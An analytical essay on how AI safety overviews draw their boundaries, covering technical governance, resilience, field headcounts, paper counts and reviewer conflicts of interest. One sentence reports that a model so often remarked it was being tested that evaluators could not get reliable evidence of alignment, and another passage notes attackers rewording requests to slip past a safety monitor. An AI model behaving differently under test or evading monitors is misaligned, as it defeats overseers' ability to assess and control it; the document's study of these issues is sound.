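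One of the study's researchers replied that Anthropic's website called the updates papers, and that they didn't want to overrule the companies' own labels. Most of the missing papers had neither the right title keywords nor a link on DeepMind's website. The researchers declined to add them afterwards because that would have made the method inconsistent between companies. This approach is reasonable, but it lets a company appear more productive by calling more of its notes papers.

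The best reason to include system cards is that they report tests on the models people use. Leaving them out can also affect an overview's conclusions. Strauss and colleagues say that only 4% of corporate papers deal with high-risk areas such as persuasion, misinformation and medical uses. They also mention that system cards acknowledge the risk of persuasion, though without corresponding safeguards. So the 4% figure fairly describes the companies' papers, but not everything they have disclosed.

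System cards are also hard to count. One card can describe dozens of experiments, and the next may repeat many of them on a newer model. The company chooses which results to include and may publish them late. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The International AI Safety Report's asterisks are a good compromise because they let readers use company evidence while seeing where it came from.

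### Allowing for what is missing

Arb Research say that relying on public information leaves them "off by some additional unknown factor". Readers can't use this warning to correct the figures, because the amount of hidden work probably differs between companies and topics. Arb's list of active organisations without public output helps only when an organisation publishes nothing at all. MIRI continued to publish some work after 2018, so under Arb's approach it would have had an ordinary entry that left out most of its research.

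Some reviewers ask organisations directly. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside reviewers graded nine companies, mostly on public material but also on survey answers. Five companies completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that doesn't answer may get a lower grade because it is secretive, even if it does as much safety work as the others.

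The answers can also be misleading. MIRI reported that its progress in 2019 had been slower than expected, but the donors' reviewer gave this little weight, reasoning that such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or sales-minded an organisation is. One commenter replied that an admission of slow progress is more believable than a boast, which seems right.

Interviews can show which research reviewers are unlikely to see in future. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of doing AI research internal, while 20% expected public release. One participant called internal-only use a big risk factor because "there's just less information". These forecasts don't show what companies have already withheld.

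Headcounts can include people who never publish, but only at organisations the compiler knows about. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) thought it had missed dozens of organisations.

Empty categories are hard to interpret with all these methods. A zero may mean that nobody tried, that a project failed, that the results are secret, or that the search missed them. Delaney and colleagues wanted to help funders avoid duplicating companies' research, but a funder who took their zero for multi-agent safety to mean that companies had done no such research might have paid for work that DeepMind had already done.

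## Is governance research part of technical AI safety?

Engineers are working on tools that would let outsiders check some of what AI companies tell them, such as how much computing power went into a model. Building these tools takes mathematics and engineering, but their purpose is to help enforce rules, so it is unclear whether an overview of technical AI safety should include them.

Much governance research draws on law, economics and political science, but some of it is technical. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines the technical part as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". This work can show where governments need to act, help them compare options, and make rules enforceable.

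Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems by activity and target. Four activities (assessment, access, verification and security) each apply to data, computing power, models and deployment. Two more, turning principles into technical requirements and monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, cut across all of these. The full chart contains 38 problem areas.

One technical problem in AI governance is finding out where a chip is. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smuggling them is easy, and officials have had no technical way to locate a chip after export. A proposed solution is to time how quickly the chip responds to messages from trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a response arrives 4 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must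 be within 600 kilometres of the server. A slow response reveals little about the chip's location, because anyone can add a delay. The method also needs an identifier that nobody can copy, or another machine near the server could respond in the chip's place.

Another problem is making sure that the model people use is the one an auditor tested. The developer could run the whole system on secure hardware that issues a certificate identifying what the auditor examined. The certificate would go into a public registry, and users could request a certificate with each answer to compare with it. If the developer had changed the system since the audit, the two would differ. This would require a lot of extra computation, and developers may update their models more often than auditors can test them.

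### Is this a separate field from AI safety?

Reuel and colleagues say technical AI governance differs from AI safety because it does not aim to make AI systems safer directly, and they exclude work that does. The distinction fits research on chip location, which does not change any model.

It works less well for evaluations. Testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't make the model safer until somebody acts on the result. Reuel and colleagues include reliable evaluations among their open problems, and by their definition much of the Shallow Review's 183-entry evaluations section could count as technical AI governance, even though Arb Research says the review leaves out "technical policy".

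The two fields also share techniques. Reuel and colleagues list unlearning, tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and building models that resist malicious modification. The Shallow Review has agendas on all three, with 18, 12 and 5 outputs respectively. A method for removing knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model works the same way whether a developer chooses to use it or a regulator requires it, so a definition based on purpose can put the same paper in either field. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say security is one of the areas closest to AI safety.

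### Where four overviews put governance

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treat governance as part of alignment, which they define as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Their survey, *AI Alignment* (later retitled *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*), divides alignment into two repeating stages, starting with "forward alignment", in which developers train a system to behave well. In "backward alignment", people gather evidence about whether the training worked and govern the system accordingly. What they learn helps set the requirements for the next round of training.

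The table compares this structure with those of three other overviews. Words in quotation marks are the overviews' own headings.

| Overview | Main headings | Treatment of governance | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow Review, 2025 | Besides a list of companies: "Black-box safety", "White-box safety", "Safety by construction", "Make AI solve it", "Theory", "Multi-agent first", "Evals" | Leaves out policy, standards, legislation and work close to "technical policy" | Researchers looking for projects, papers or people |
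| Ji and colleagues | "Learning from Feedback", "Learning under Distribution Shift", "Assurance", "Governance" | Makes it one of four parts of alignment | AI researchers new to alignment |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | "Risk Assessment", "Developing Trustworthy, Secure and Reliable Systems", "Control", "Societal Resilience" | Leaves out policy research but includes many tools for governance | Funders, governments and developers |
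| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Risks, safeguards and risk management (a paraphrase) | Covers it alongside technical safeguards | Policymakers |

The cycle that Ji and colleagues describe is a good reason to mention governance in a survey of alignment. If a regulator requires models to refuse certain requests, developers will train the next version to refuse them. But the survey's governance chapter also lists job losses, inequality and monopolies as problems that need governance, and an AI system could cause all of these even if it did exactly what people intended.

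The survey also matches each line of research to four objectives, which are robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Every governance entry has all four as primary objectives, and no technical method does. A reader therefore can't use the scheme to tell what licensing contributes that auditing doesn't. Governance is one of the survey's four parts but takes up only about five of the first 57 pages in the February 2024 version.

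*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has the opposite problem, since its stated scope is narrower than its contents. It limits itself to technical research and says that "AI policy research is out of scope". Yet its section on "Downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction" includes social science, though of a kind that is useful for deciding what engineers should test. The section covers effects on jobs, education and mental health, and cites a study of Reddit posts in which discussion of emotional dependence on ChatGPT rose nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported it.

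Another section, "Secure evaluation infrastructure", is closer to engineering. It describes an ideal setup where auditors can test a model but not copy its parameters, and the developer can't see exactly which tests they run. The contributors also put hardware that can prove how people are using it under "Control". They therefore count as technical AI safety some of the work that Reuel and colleagues place outside it. Stephen Casper is a lead writer of one document and a co-author of the other, so the difference is probably more about labels than beliefs about the research.

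In practice, the Singapore rule seems to exclude advice on which laws to pass, but not every subject related to governance. Leaving out that advice may have made it easier to reach agreement among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from competing American and Chinese companies.

Most of the differences between the four overviews come from what their readers need. A researcher choosing an interpretability project doesn't need a summary of the EU's AI Act. To judge a proposed safeguard, a minister has to know which risk it addresses and who would have to apply it, so the International AI Safety Report covers these subjects together. In a forum post announcing *AI Alignment*, the survey team hoped it would be "a good starting point" for AI researchers new to the field, and newcomers benefit from seeing how the field's parts connect.

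Readership doesn't fully explain how overviews classify research, however. Reuel and colleagues write partly for researchers and funders, as do the Singapore contributors, but the two groups classify hardware verification differently.

### Work on the borderline

Dangerous-capability evaluations are the easiest borderline case to include. The technical task is to get a model to show what it can do. In an "uplift study", for example, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Such tests are seriously limited because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and because some models recognise that they are being tested. According to the Singapore Consensus, Apollo Research concluded that its evaluations of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it was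 being tested.

Governance becomes relevant when somebody has to act on the results. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a step in making a weapon without help from a model, and 15% can with it. Researchers can measure this difference and say how certain they are of it, but they can't determine from the data alone whether the developer should release the model, or whether the developer should be the one to decide.

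Safety cases also have a technical part and a governance part. Suppose a developer argues that a chatbot is safe to release because a monitor blocks 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. If attackers make 10,000 requests, about 100 will succeed. Researchers can test the 99% figure and see whether attackers can lower it by rewording their requests. Whether 100 successes would be acceptable depends on how much damage each could do and how much risk society will tolerate. The Singapore Consensus discusses safety cases under risk assessment and says developers must consider a system's whole life cycle and its interactions with the outside world. An overview of technical work can cover methods for building and checking these arguments without saying how strong they must be.

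A watermark is a signal in AI-generated content that people don't notice but a program can detect. Designing one is a technical problem, and it is harder for text than for images or audio, whose continuous values leave more room to hide a signal. Governance determines who has to add watermarks and whether companies use a common standard.

Reuel and colleagues judged that the tools available at the time could not meet the EU AI Act's requirements for detecting AI-generated media. The Singapore contributors accept that people can remove watermarks, but compare watermarks to fingerprints, which help investigators even though criminals can avoid leaving them. They think the largest barrier is now standardisation and getting the technique into products. If so, an overview limited to new watermarking methods would miss the main obstacle. Arb's rule would probably exclude watermarking in any case,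 because much of the purpose of watermarking is to counter misuse.

Verifying computing use is highly technical work done almost entirely for governance. Suppose a law requires companies to report any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a since-revoked 2023 US executive order. A company could split a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations among ten cloud accounts, so that each used only 2 × 10²⁵. Cloud providers would need to recognise that these jobs were parts of one run, preferably without looking at customers' private data.

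In another approach, a developer records hashes of a model's parameters at intervals during training. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same code, so the hash commits the developer to particular parameters without revealing them. Inspectors could later use a trusted group of computers to check that the training the developer described would have produced those parameters. This is difficult because training involves randomness and because checking the largest models takes a lot of computation.

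Few people would need this research without a rule or agreement to enforce, which is a good reason to call it governance. But a policy specialist would struggle to review it, because the main difficulties are in cryptography and hardware. The mechanisms it develops could also let a government monitor people who use chips for legitimate purposes. Engineers can reduce that danger by designing mechanisms that reveal only what each check requires.

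Risk management as a whole is furthest from technical research, but parts of it are technical. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mostly follows the structure of ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk. The standard separates risk *analysis*, in which people gather information and estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk *evaluation*, in which they decide whether the risk is acceptable. A safety researcher can contribute directly to the analysis but has no special authority over the evaluation.

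The paper's section on mitigation covers only measures that make harm less likely or less severe, from filtering training data to steps that involve the whole AI ecosystem. Insurance that only pays for damage would not qualify, although a company might consider it good risk management. One of the paper's three types of open problem arises when organisations fail to apply practices that experts already agree on and that fit established frameworks, and a new algorithm is unlikely to solve this type of problem.

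### Should one overview cover both?

Governance requires different skills from most safety research, which is the usual argument for treating the two separately. This is true of technical governance as well as of law and political science. In a guide for readers with different backgrounds, Reuel and colleagues suggest problems in assessment, access, verification and security to cryptographers, but no verification problems to specialists in applied machine learning. A team of alignment researchers spending two hours on each entry would probably review technical governance badly. However, the same argument would separate interpretability from agent foundations, which the Shallow Review covers together.

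Length is a stronger reason to leave governance out. Reuel and colleagues' overview covers only technical governance and has 33 authors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves out communication, monitoring and record-keeping to keep the subject manageable, even though most risk management standards include them. Adding all of governance to a review that already has about 800 links would make it much less useful to its current readers.

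Laws also go out of date differently from techniques. Reuel and colleagues cite the 2023 executive order as one reason to develop ways of classifying computing jobs. The order is no longer in force, but anyone who wants a similar rule would still need such methods. An overview that described the technical problem would therefore have stayed current longer than one that described the order.

The best argument for including governance is that safety techniques prevent harm only if somebody uses them. The Singapore Consensus says that researchers had predicted some prominent recent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them. It describes the science on child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature, and lists the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and the need for safeguards that users can't easily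 remove. A funder who read only about new methods might pay for another detector when getting companies to adopt an existing one would be more useful.

This argument matters most for overviews that guide spending, and less for a researcher looking up a particular technique. It also supports reporting whether developers use each technique more strongly than it supports reviewing legal scholarship. The Shallow Review could add a line about adoption to each agenda without covering policy as a subject.

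The main Singapore report limits its length by covering only research priorities and leaving the management of risks from AI agents to a companion report. The companion report sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs. For each, it describes technical practices from industry and relevant rules in places including the US, China, Singapore and the EU.

### The case for including resilience

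Societal resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The Singapore Consensus made it a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents suggested that prevention was not enough. Its priorities include fixing software vulnerabilities faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and sharing reports of serious incidents.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. If they are right, a list of techniques for controlling models leaves out much of what will determine how well society copes.

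Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, strengthen the case. The Singapore contributors estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Suppose a company builds a model that can find serious software vulnerabilities and stops criminals from using it. If an open model with the same ability appears within a year and users can remove its safeguards, the company's controls will only have delayed criminals' access. How useful that delay is depends on how many vulnerabilities people fix in the meantime.

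The Shallow Review explicitly leaves out resilience, and Reuel and colleagues leave out the use of AI to defend against harm from other AI. A tool that finds and repairs vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them is clearly technical and could prevent a lot of damage, but it could therefore be missing from both the safety overview and the technical governance overview. A reader of only these two documents could not tell whether resilience was neglected or just out of scope.

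Covering all of resilience would be impractical, because it includes hospital planning, public education and power grid security. Most people who work on these subjects don't think of themselves as AI safety researchers. The Singapore chapter already includes the public's ability to recognise scams and the design of markets for AI agents, which is a stretch for a chapter limited to technical research. Automated patching and DNA screening are easier to include, since they are at least as technical as watermarking and researchers can test how well they work.

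## How much does the size of the field change when the boundary moves?

Including governance nearly doubles one well-known estimate of how many people work on AI safety. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Other choices about what to count can change the total even more.

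### Counting people

McAleese listed organisations known for AI safety work and estimated the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. McAleese acknowledges that the final figures are intuitive guesses. The technical list totals 604 FTE at active organisations, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on iterative alignment alone, mostly in the post-training teams that adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. McAleese estimated only 90 for all technical safety work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined. McAleese told a commenter surprised by the company figures that they cover only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and that many other employees might contribute some of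 the time. Both estimates can be right only if this rule excludes most post-training staff.

At the other extreme, Arb Research estimate that 2 to 20 FTE work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The four papers they list on the topic have 21 authors, so the low end is plausible only if most of these authors spend little time on it.

The most recent count is a rough estimate of safety staffing at AI companies in Olson's March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives a total of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. McAleese counts 85 at the first three and doesn't list xAI. The gap is widest for OpenAI, which has about 200 safety staff according to Mentat and 15 according to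 McAleese. Hiring is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks McAleese's total of 1,100 may be too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* suggests that a few thousand people work on major AI risks.

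| Estimate | Who counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Arb Research, weak-to-strong generalisation | People on one small agenda | 2–20 FTE |
| Olson, as reported by Mentat | Safety staff at four companies, with "safety" undefined | About 373 people |
| Arb Research, iterative alignment | Mostly companies' post-training staff | More than 500 FTE |
| McAleese, technical | Full-time safety teams at known organisations | 604 FTE |
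| McAleese, total | The same, plus policy, governance and advocacy | About 1,100 FTE |
| 80,000 Hours | People working on major AI risks, whatever their employer calls it | A few thousand people |

### Counting papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) lists 11,829 American safety articles for 2019 to 2024 and says these are 21% of the world total. Allowing for rounding, that implies 55,000 to 58,000 articles worldwide.

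The total is so high because the definition is broad. ETO counts research that helps AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with "minimal adverse side effects". Unless evidence shows otherwise, its staff assume that developers don't intend anything illegal or widely condemned. A credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates is therefore not working as intended, so research on the problem counts. Research on robustness, explainability, alignment and coordination between AI systems and people also counts.

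ETO's definition is wider than Arb's in some ways but narrower in others. It excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. Applied strictly, these criteria would probably rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a good deal of agent foundations. The definition also excludes theoretical arguments about what fairness means and most research on protecting private data in machine learning.

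A count posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 used a narrower definition. Its compilers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. They put truthfulness, explainability and fairness in separate categories, which left 2,328 safety papers. That is six times Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 383, but about a third of Roytburg and Miller's 6,442, which includes ethics papers.

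The compilers found only nine conference papers on control from an eight-year period, whereas Arb list 22 outputs on control for 2025 alone. Much of this research appears in preprints and blog posts, so an overview can miss much of a research agenda because of the sources it uses, even when its definition of the field includes that agenda.

The conference data also show how much safety research happens outside dedicated organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder that the compilers tracked. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers they could check were. They think they missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the change. Most people who wrote the other 804 papers would not appear in a headcount like McAleese's.

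### Leech's argument about academia

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech of Arb Research argued that headcounts were missing academics. He quotes several claims that the field was tiny, including a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people worked on making AI safe. One funding estimate, according to a footnote, left out people working on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons".

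Counts based on the safety community were small at the time. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, of whom 37 worked on safety full time. Leech also estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If even a tiny fraction of their work helped with the long-term problem of controlling advanced AI, it could match the safety community's contribution.

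Leech calculated the relevant fraction as (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*). Here *C* is the share of academic AI work on capabilities and *S* is the share on short-term safety. *CS* is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and *SL* is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

As an invented example, suppose that *C* is 95%, *S* is 2%, *CS* is 5% and *SL* is 10%. The fraction is then 0.00475 + 0.002, or 0.675%, which is about 630 of 93,500 academics. Leech also assumed that such work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the long-term problem, so 630 people would contribute as much as about 126 dedicated researchers.

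The result is proportional to *SL*, which multiplies both terms. It falls from 126 to 13 if *SL* is 1%, and rises to 379 if *SL* is 30%. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether work on current systems will help with much more advanced ones, which nobody can measure yet.

The commenters mainly disputed the discount. One thought that alignment probably needs focused attention and that the safety community had done about 70% of the field's work by value, which would imply a discount of more than 80%. Another thought that not knowing about existential risk might make a researcher's work 10% to 98% less useful. Leech later judged that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

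Leech also predicted that academia might eventually do more safety research than the dedicated community. The conference data suggest that people outside that community now write most of the safety papers at these venues, though they don't show whose work is more useful.

### A recount with a moving boundary

No one seems to have counted academic robustness or ethics researchers directly, so the recount below depends on these assumptions:

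1. Safety organisations have 604 FTE, as McAleese estimates. The high figure is double that, because one commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen in the latest revision and inferred that the current total might be 50–100% too low.
2. Post-training teams add 500 FTE, which is Arb's minimum. The low figure is 410, in case both counts include McAleese's 90 company researchers. The high figure of 1,000 is a guess.
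3. One per cent of academic AI researchers work on robustness, with a range of 0.5% to 1.5%. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety, broadly defined, made up about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023, so robustness alone is probably below that. Applied to Leech's range of 84,000 to 103,000 academics, this gives 420 to 1,545 people, with a central figure of 935.
4. There are as many ethics researchers as robustness researchers. This is little more than a guess, although Roytburg and Miller found similar numbers of purely safety and purely ethics papers.

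Leech's academic total is from 2020 and is probably too low now. But the recount treats academics as full-time researchers although many also teach, which makes the result too high. The shares in the table use the central figures.

| | Safety organisations only | Plus post-training staff | Plus robustness researchers | Plus ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Central total** | 604 | 1,104 | 2,039 | 2,974 |
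| **Range** | 604–1,208 | 1,014–2,208 | 1,434–3,753 | 1,854–5,298 |
| Interpretability | 20% | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| Evaluations | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| Agent foundations | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Other work at safety organisations | 62% | 34% | 18% | 13% |
| Post-training | – | 45% | 25% | 17% |
| Academic robustness | – | – | 46% | 31% |
| Ethics | – | – | – | 31% |

Widening the boundary makes the field almost five times larger. Interpretability's share falls from about 20% to 4%, though other combinations of the low and high assumptions put it anywhere from 3% to 10%. The starting share is also rough, because McAleese assigns each organisation to a single category and so counts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability.

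The shares also depend on how reviewers define each agenda. ETO counts research on explainability, much of which is close to interpretability. If that area had 500 academics and a reviewer added them to the interpretability row, interpretability's share of the broadest total would rise from 4% to 18%, close to its original share.

### Growth rates and other comparisons

Applying the 2025 analysis's method to the organisations that existed in 2022 gives 386 technical FTE for that year, and growth of 16% a year since then. McAleese's 2022 estimate was 300, which would mean that the field had doubled in three years, growing by 26% a year. The two figures for 2022 differ because the 2025 analysis includes more organisations and assumes that each has had its current staff since it was founded, whereas the earlier one assumed that each started with one person and grew steadily.

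That figure is probably too low, because existing organisations have hired people since 2022. Under the newer method, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese's own estimate of 21% a year, from a curve fitted to 2010–2025, has the same problem.

Comparing the 300 people that 80,000 Hours counted in 2022 with McAleese's 1,100 in 2025 also overstates the field's growth, because part of the difference comes from switching sources. The 80,000 Hours figure covered everyone working on catastrophic risks from AI. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400 FTE, of which 300 were technical and 100 non-technical.

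The Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) successive totals of about 30,000, 45,000 and 56,000 articles don't show growth either, because the periods overlap and the data sources changed. Even within a single release, growth depends on the definition. ETO reported 315% growth between 2017 and 2022 under its broad definition, while the narrower conference count rose elevenfold, from 9 papers in 2019 to 101 in 2023.

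Dividing papers by people does not measure productivity either, because most of the papers' authors are not in the headcount. ETO's total of over 9,000 articles a year would come to about 15 for each of McAleese's 604 FTE.

### Is AI safety neglected?

People choosing careers or donations often prefer neglected problems, because an extra person or dollar may achieve more where there are few already. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* says only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, and gives this as one reason to work on them.

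The recount's broadest total is also a few thousand, but that doesn't confirm 80,000 Hours' estimate. The recount includes fairness researchers and post-training staff, many of whom 80,000 Hours would probably leave out, and it excludes the policy staff whom 80,000 Hours includes.

Some agendas are clearly small. McAleese lists 8 FTE at active organisations devoted to agent foundations and 11 at those devoted to control. Hundreds of people work on post-training, which most of the industry funds. So few people may work on keeping control of highly advanced AI, even though many work on making AI systems behave well.

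An argument that a problem is neglected is flawed if it counts the people working on only part of that problem. Olson's column has this weakness. It opens by suggesting that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, then cites AI's errors and its effects on mental health as reasons for alarm. Many post-training staff work on reducing errors, and it is unclear whether Olson counted them.

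A large total can also be misleading. One commenter on Leech's post pointed out that some parts of AI safety can replace each other while others can't. If either of two methods of supervising advanced AI would work alone, a shortage of researchers on one matters little. But if safety requires both robustness and alignment, a thousand more robustness researchers won't make up for a shortage of alignment researchers.

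Comparisons with other fields have the same boundary problem. 80,000 Hours notes that the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, but many of them presumably don't do research. A commenter on McAleese's analysis compared AI safety with climate change jobs, and another objected that official counts of "green jobs" aren't counts of researchers. McAleese suggested the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, as a closer match. By that standard, a few thousand people might be enough to make real progress.

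Leech didn't think that counting academics should change the priority of AI safety, because the field would still be extremely small compared with investment in AI capabilities. Others added that almost every cause gets indirect help from academia. One commenter said that nobody would stop calling animal welfare neglected just because many academics study animals. A donor who counts robustness researchers towards AI safety would also have to count some zoologists towards animal welfare to compare the two causes fairly.

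## Do reviewers' affiliations and agendas shape coverage?

Many people who write overviews of AI safety have a stake in the field. Some work for organisations they cover, some take money from the field's main funders, and many know the researchers personally. These ties create conflicts of interest, which are a reason to suspect that a reviewer might favour work for reasons other than its merits. Showing that a conflict distorted coverage would take evidence that a reviewer without the tie would have written a different overview, and no one seems to have collected such evidence systematically for AI safety.

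### How a tie could affect an overview

The table gives examples of how funding, employment, familiarity and the wish to promote an agenda could each affect a reviewer's decisions.

| Influence | Scope rule | Source rule | Screening | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Defining the field around what the funder supports | Searching the funder's lists of grants | Keeping borderline papers by other grantees | Writing longer or kinder entries on grantees |
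| Employment | Leaving out a topic that embarrasses the employer | Counting the employer's blog posts as literature | Trusting colleagues' results more readily | Describing projects in detail because the details are to hand |
| Familiarity | Splitting one's own subfield into several topics and merging others | Searching the venues one already reads | Recognising an important paper only in one's own area | Explaining familiar work at length |
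| Promoting an agenda | Making a favourite problem central to the definition | Admitting the formats that allies use | Treating criticism as off-topic | Putting the favourite approach first |

Reviewers' affiliations and agendas can shape coverage without bad faith, and several influences often favor the same topic. A researcher with a grant to study interpretability also knows interpretability best and probably thinks it important.

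Bias from familiarity is especially hard to remove because familiarity also makes a reviewer competent. Outsiders have biases too. One outsider, who has a background in investment and wrote the annual review for donors, found essays easier to judge than technical papers, despite believing that the technical papers were much more valuable.

Reviewers' familiarity with a research community affects coverage most when the inclusion rules are loose. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) collected every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by novelty and karma, a score based on users' votes. The team also searched conferences and arXiv for work that doesn't appear on the forums. But they wrote that "the inclusion criterion is vibes", meaning whether something seemed relevant to them. Reviewers who learned what counts as relevant from the Alignment Forum will tend to judge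 its posts relevant.

An overview can also adopt someone's agenda by borrowing their framework. The 2024 and 2025 editions assess each research agenda against one researcher's list of alignment problems, such as "Superintelligence can fool human supervisors". The 2024 edition found that evaluations helped with none of these problems. The 2025 edition still gave evaluations their own top-level section, so the framework did not determine how much space they got.

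### What reviewers disclose

In the 2020 edition of the review for donors, the reviewer listed specific ties, including a past summer fellowship at MIRI and contract work that the reviewer's wife had done for Open Philanthropy. By 2021 the reviewer had many more conflicts and could not disclose some of them because of another ethical obligation. The reviewer therefore told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review.

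One commenter objected that a blanket warning was little help, and suggested stating whether the reviewer had no conflict, a mild one or a stronger one with each organisation. The reviewer had tried something similar in a draft, but the obligation made it hard to reveal even that a conflict with a particular organisation existed. The warning was honest, but readers couldn't use it to decide which judgements to discount.

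The reviewer's disclosed ties are a poor predictor of the decisions. Despite the fellowship and years of donations, the reviewer chose not to give to MIRI in 2019 or 2020, mainly because it had published so little. This is only one case, and a reviewer who worries about seeming partial may be too hard on an organisation they once belonged to.

Private access may have mattered more. The reviewer preferred public information, arguing that inside information favours people one is socially close to. But the reviewer's 2021 donation went to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers and small projects. The reviewer thought the fund's public disclosure had been weak that year but its private disclosure was adequate. An organisation that shared nothing privately could not have benefited in this way.

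The reviewer had also asked organisations which other organisation they would most like to see funded, and this fund was by far the most common answer. The reviewer acknowledged that some respondents might have hoped for grants from it. Organisations with closer social ties to the reviewer were also probably more willing to answer.

The Shallow Review's first edition, in 2023, explicitly disclosed conflicts of interest. Its author often worked with two groups in the field and had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant to support the review. It also encouraged readers to donate to that fund. In 2024 the team thanked donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, and Open Philanthropy for additional money. Arb Research names Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, as the funder of the 2025 edition.

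Some disclosures concern a reviewer's knowledge instead of money. A postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley posted a taxonomy of technical AI safety in 2025 and warned that it was probably biased towards the areas the researcher knew best. The taxonomy has 31 topics in eight groups. It covers fairness only briefly because the researcher considered it less associated with safety. The warning would be more useful if it named the areas the researcher knew best, since readers could then check whether those areas had received more topics.

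Academic surveys list their authors' affiliations on the title page. Peking University researchers led *AI Alignment*, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had authors at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. Affiliations show who employs the authors, but readers have to work out for themselves which of the cited projects those authors took part in. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that adding their own keywords to papers introduced bias. This disclosure is more directly useful because it tells readers which step to check.

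### Does the Shallow Review favour its funder or its helpers?

Arb Research names the funders of many research agendas, so readers can look for a pattern. The table covers the first 27 agendas with a funding entry in the 2025 review, excluding the section on companies. They run from alignment during pretraining to causal abstractions, a method for checking whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The outputs are the papers and posts the review lists for each agenda.

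| Funders named | Agendas | Median outputs | Mean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include Coefficient Giving or Open Philanthropy | 11 | 11 | 14.2 |
| Others only, or unclear | 16 | 4.5 | 6.9 |

The agendas that the review's own funder supports have about twice as many outputs as the others. One of them, sparse coding, has 44, but leaving it out lowers the mean only to 11.2 and doesn't change the median.

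Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so would fair reviewing. Grants pay for research, so agendas with more grants should produce more papers. A large funder may also choose areas that are already active. The reviewers do not seem to have protected these agendas from criticism, since nine of the 11 entries list critiques. The entry on sparse coding, for example, links to "The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising".

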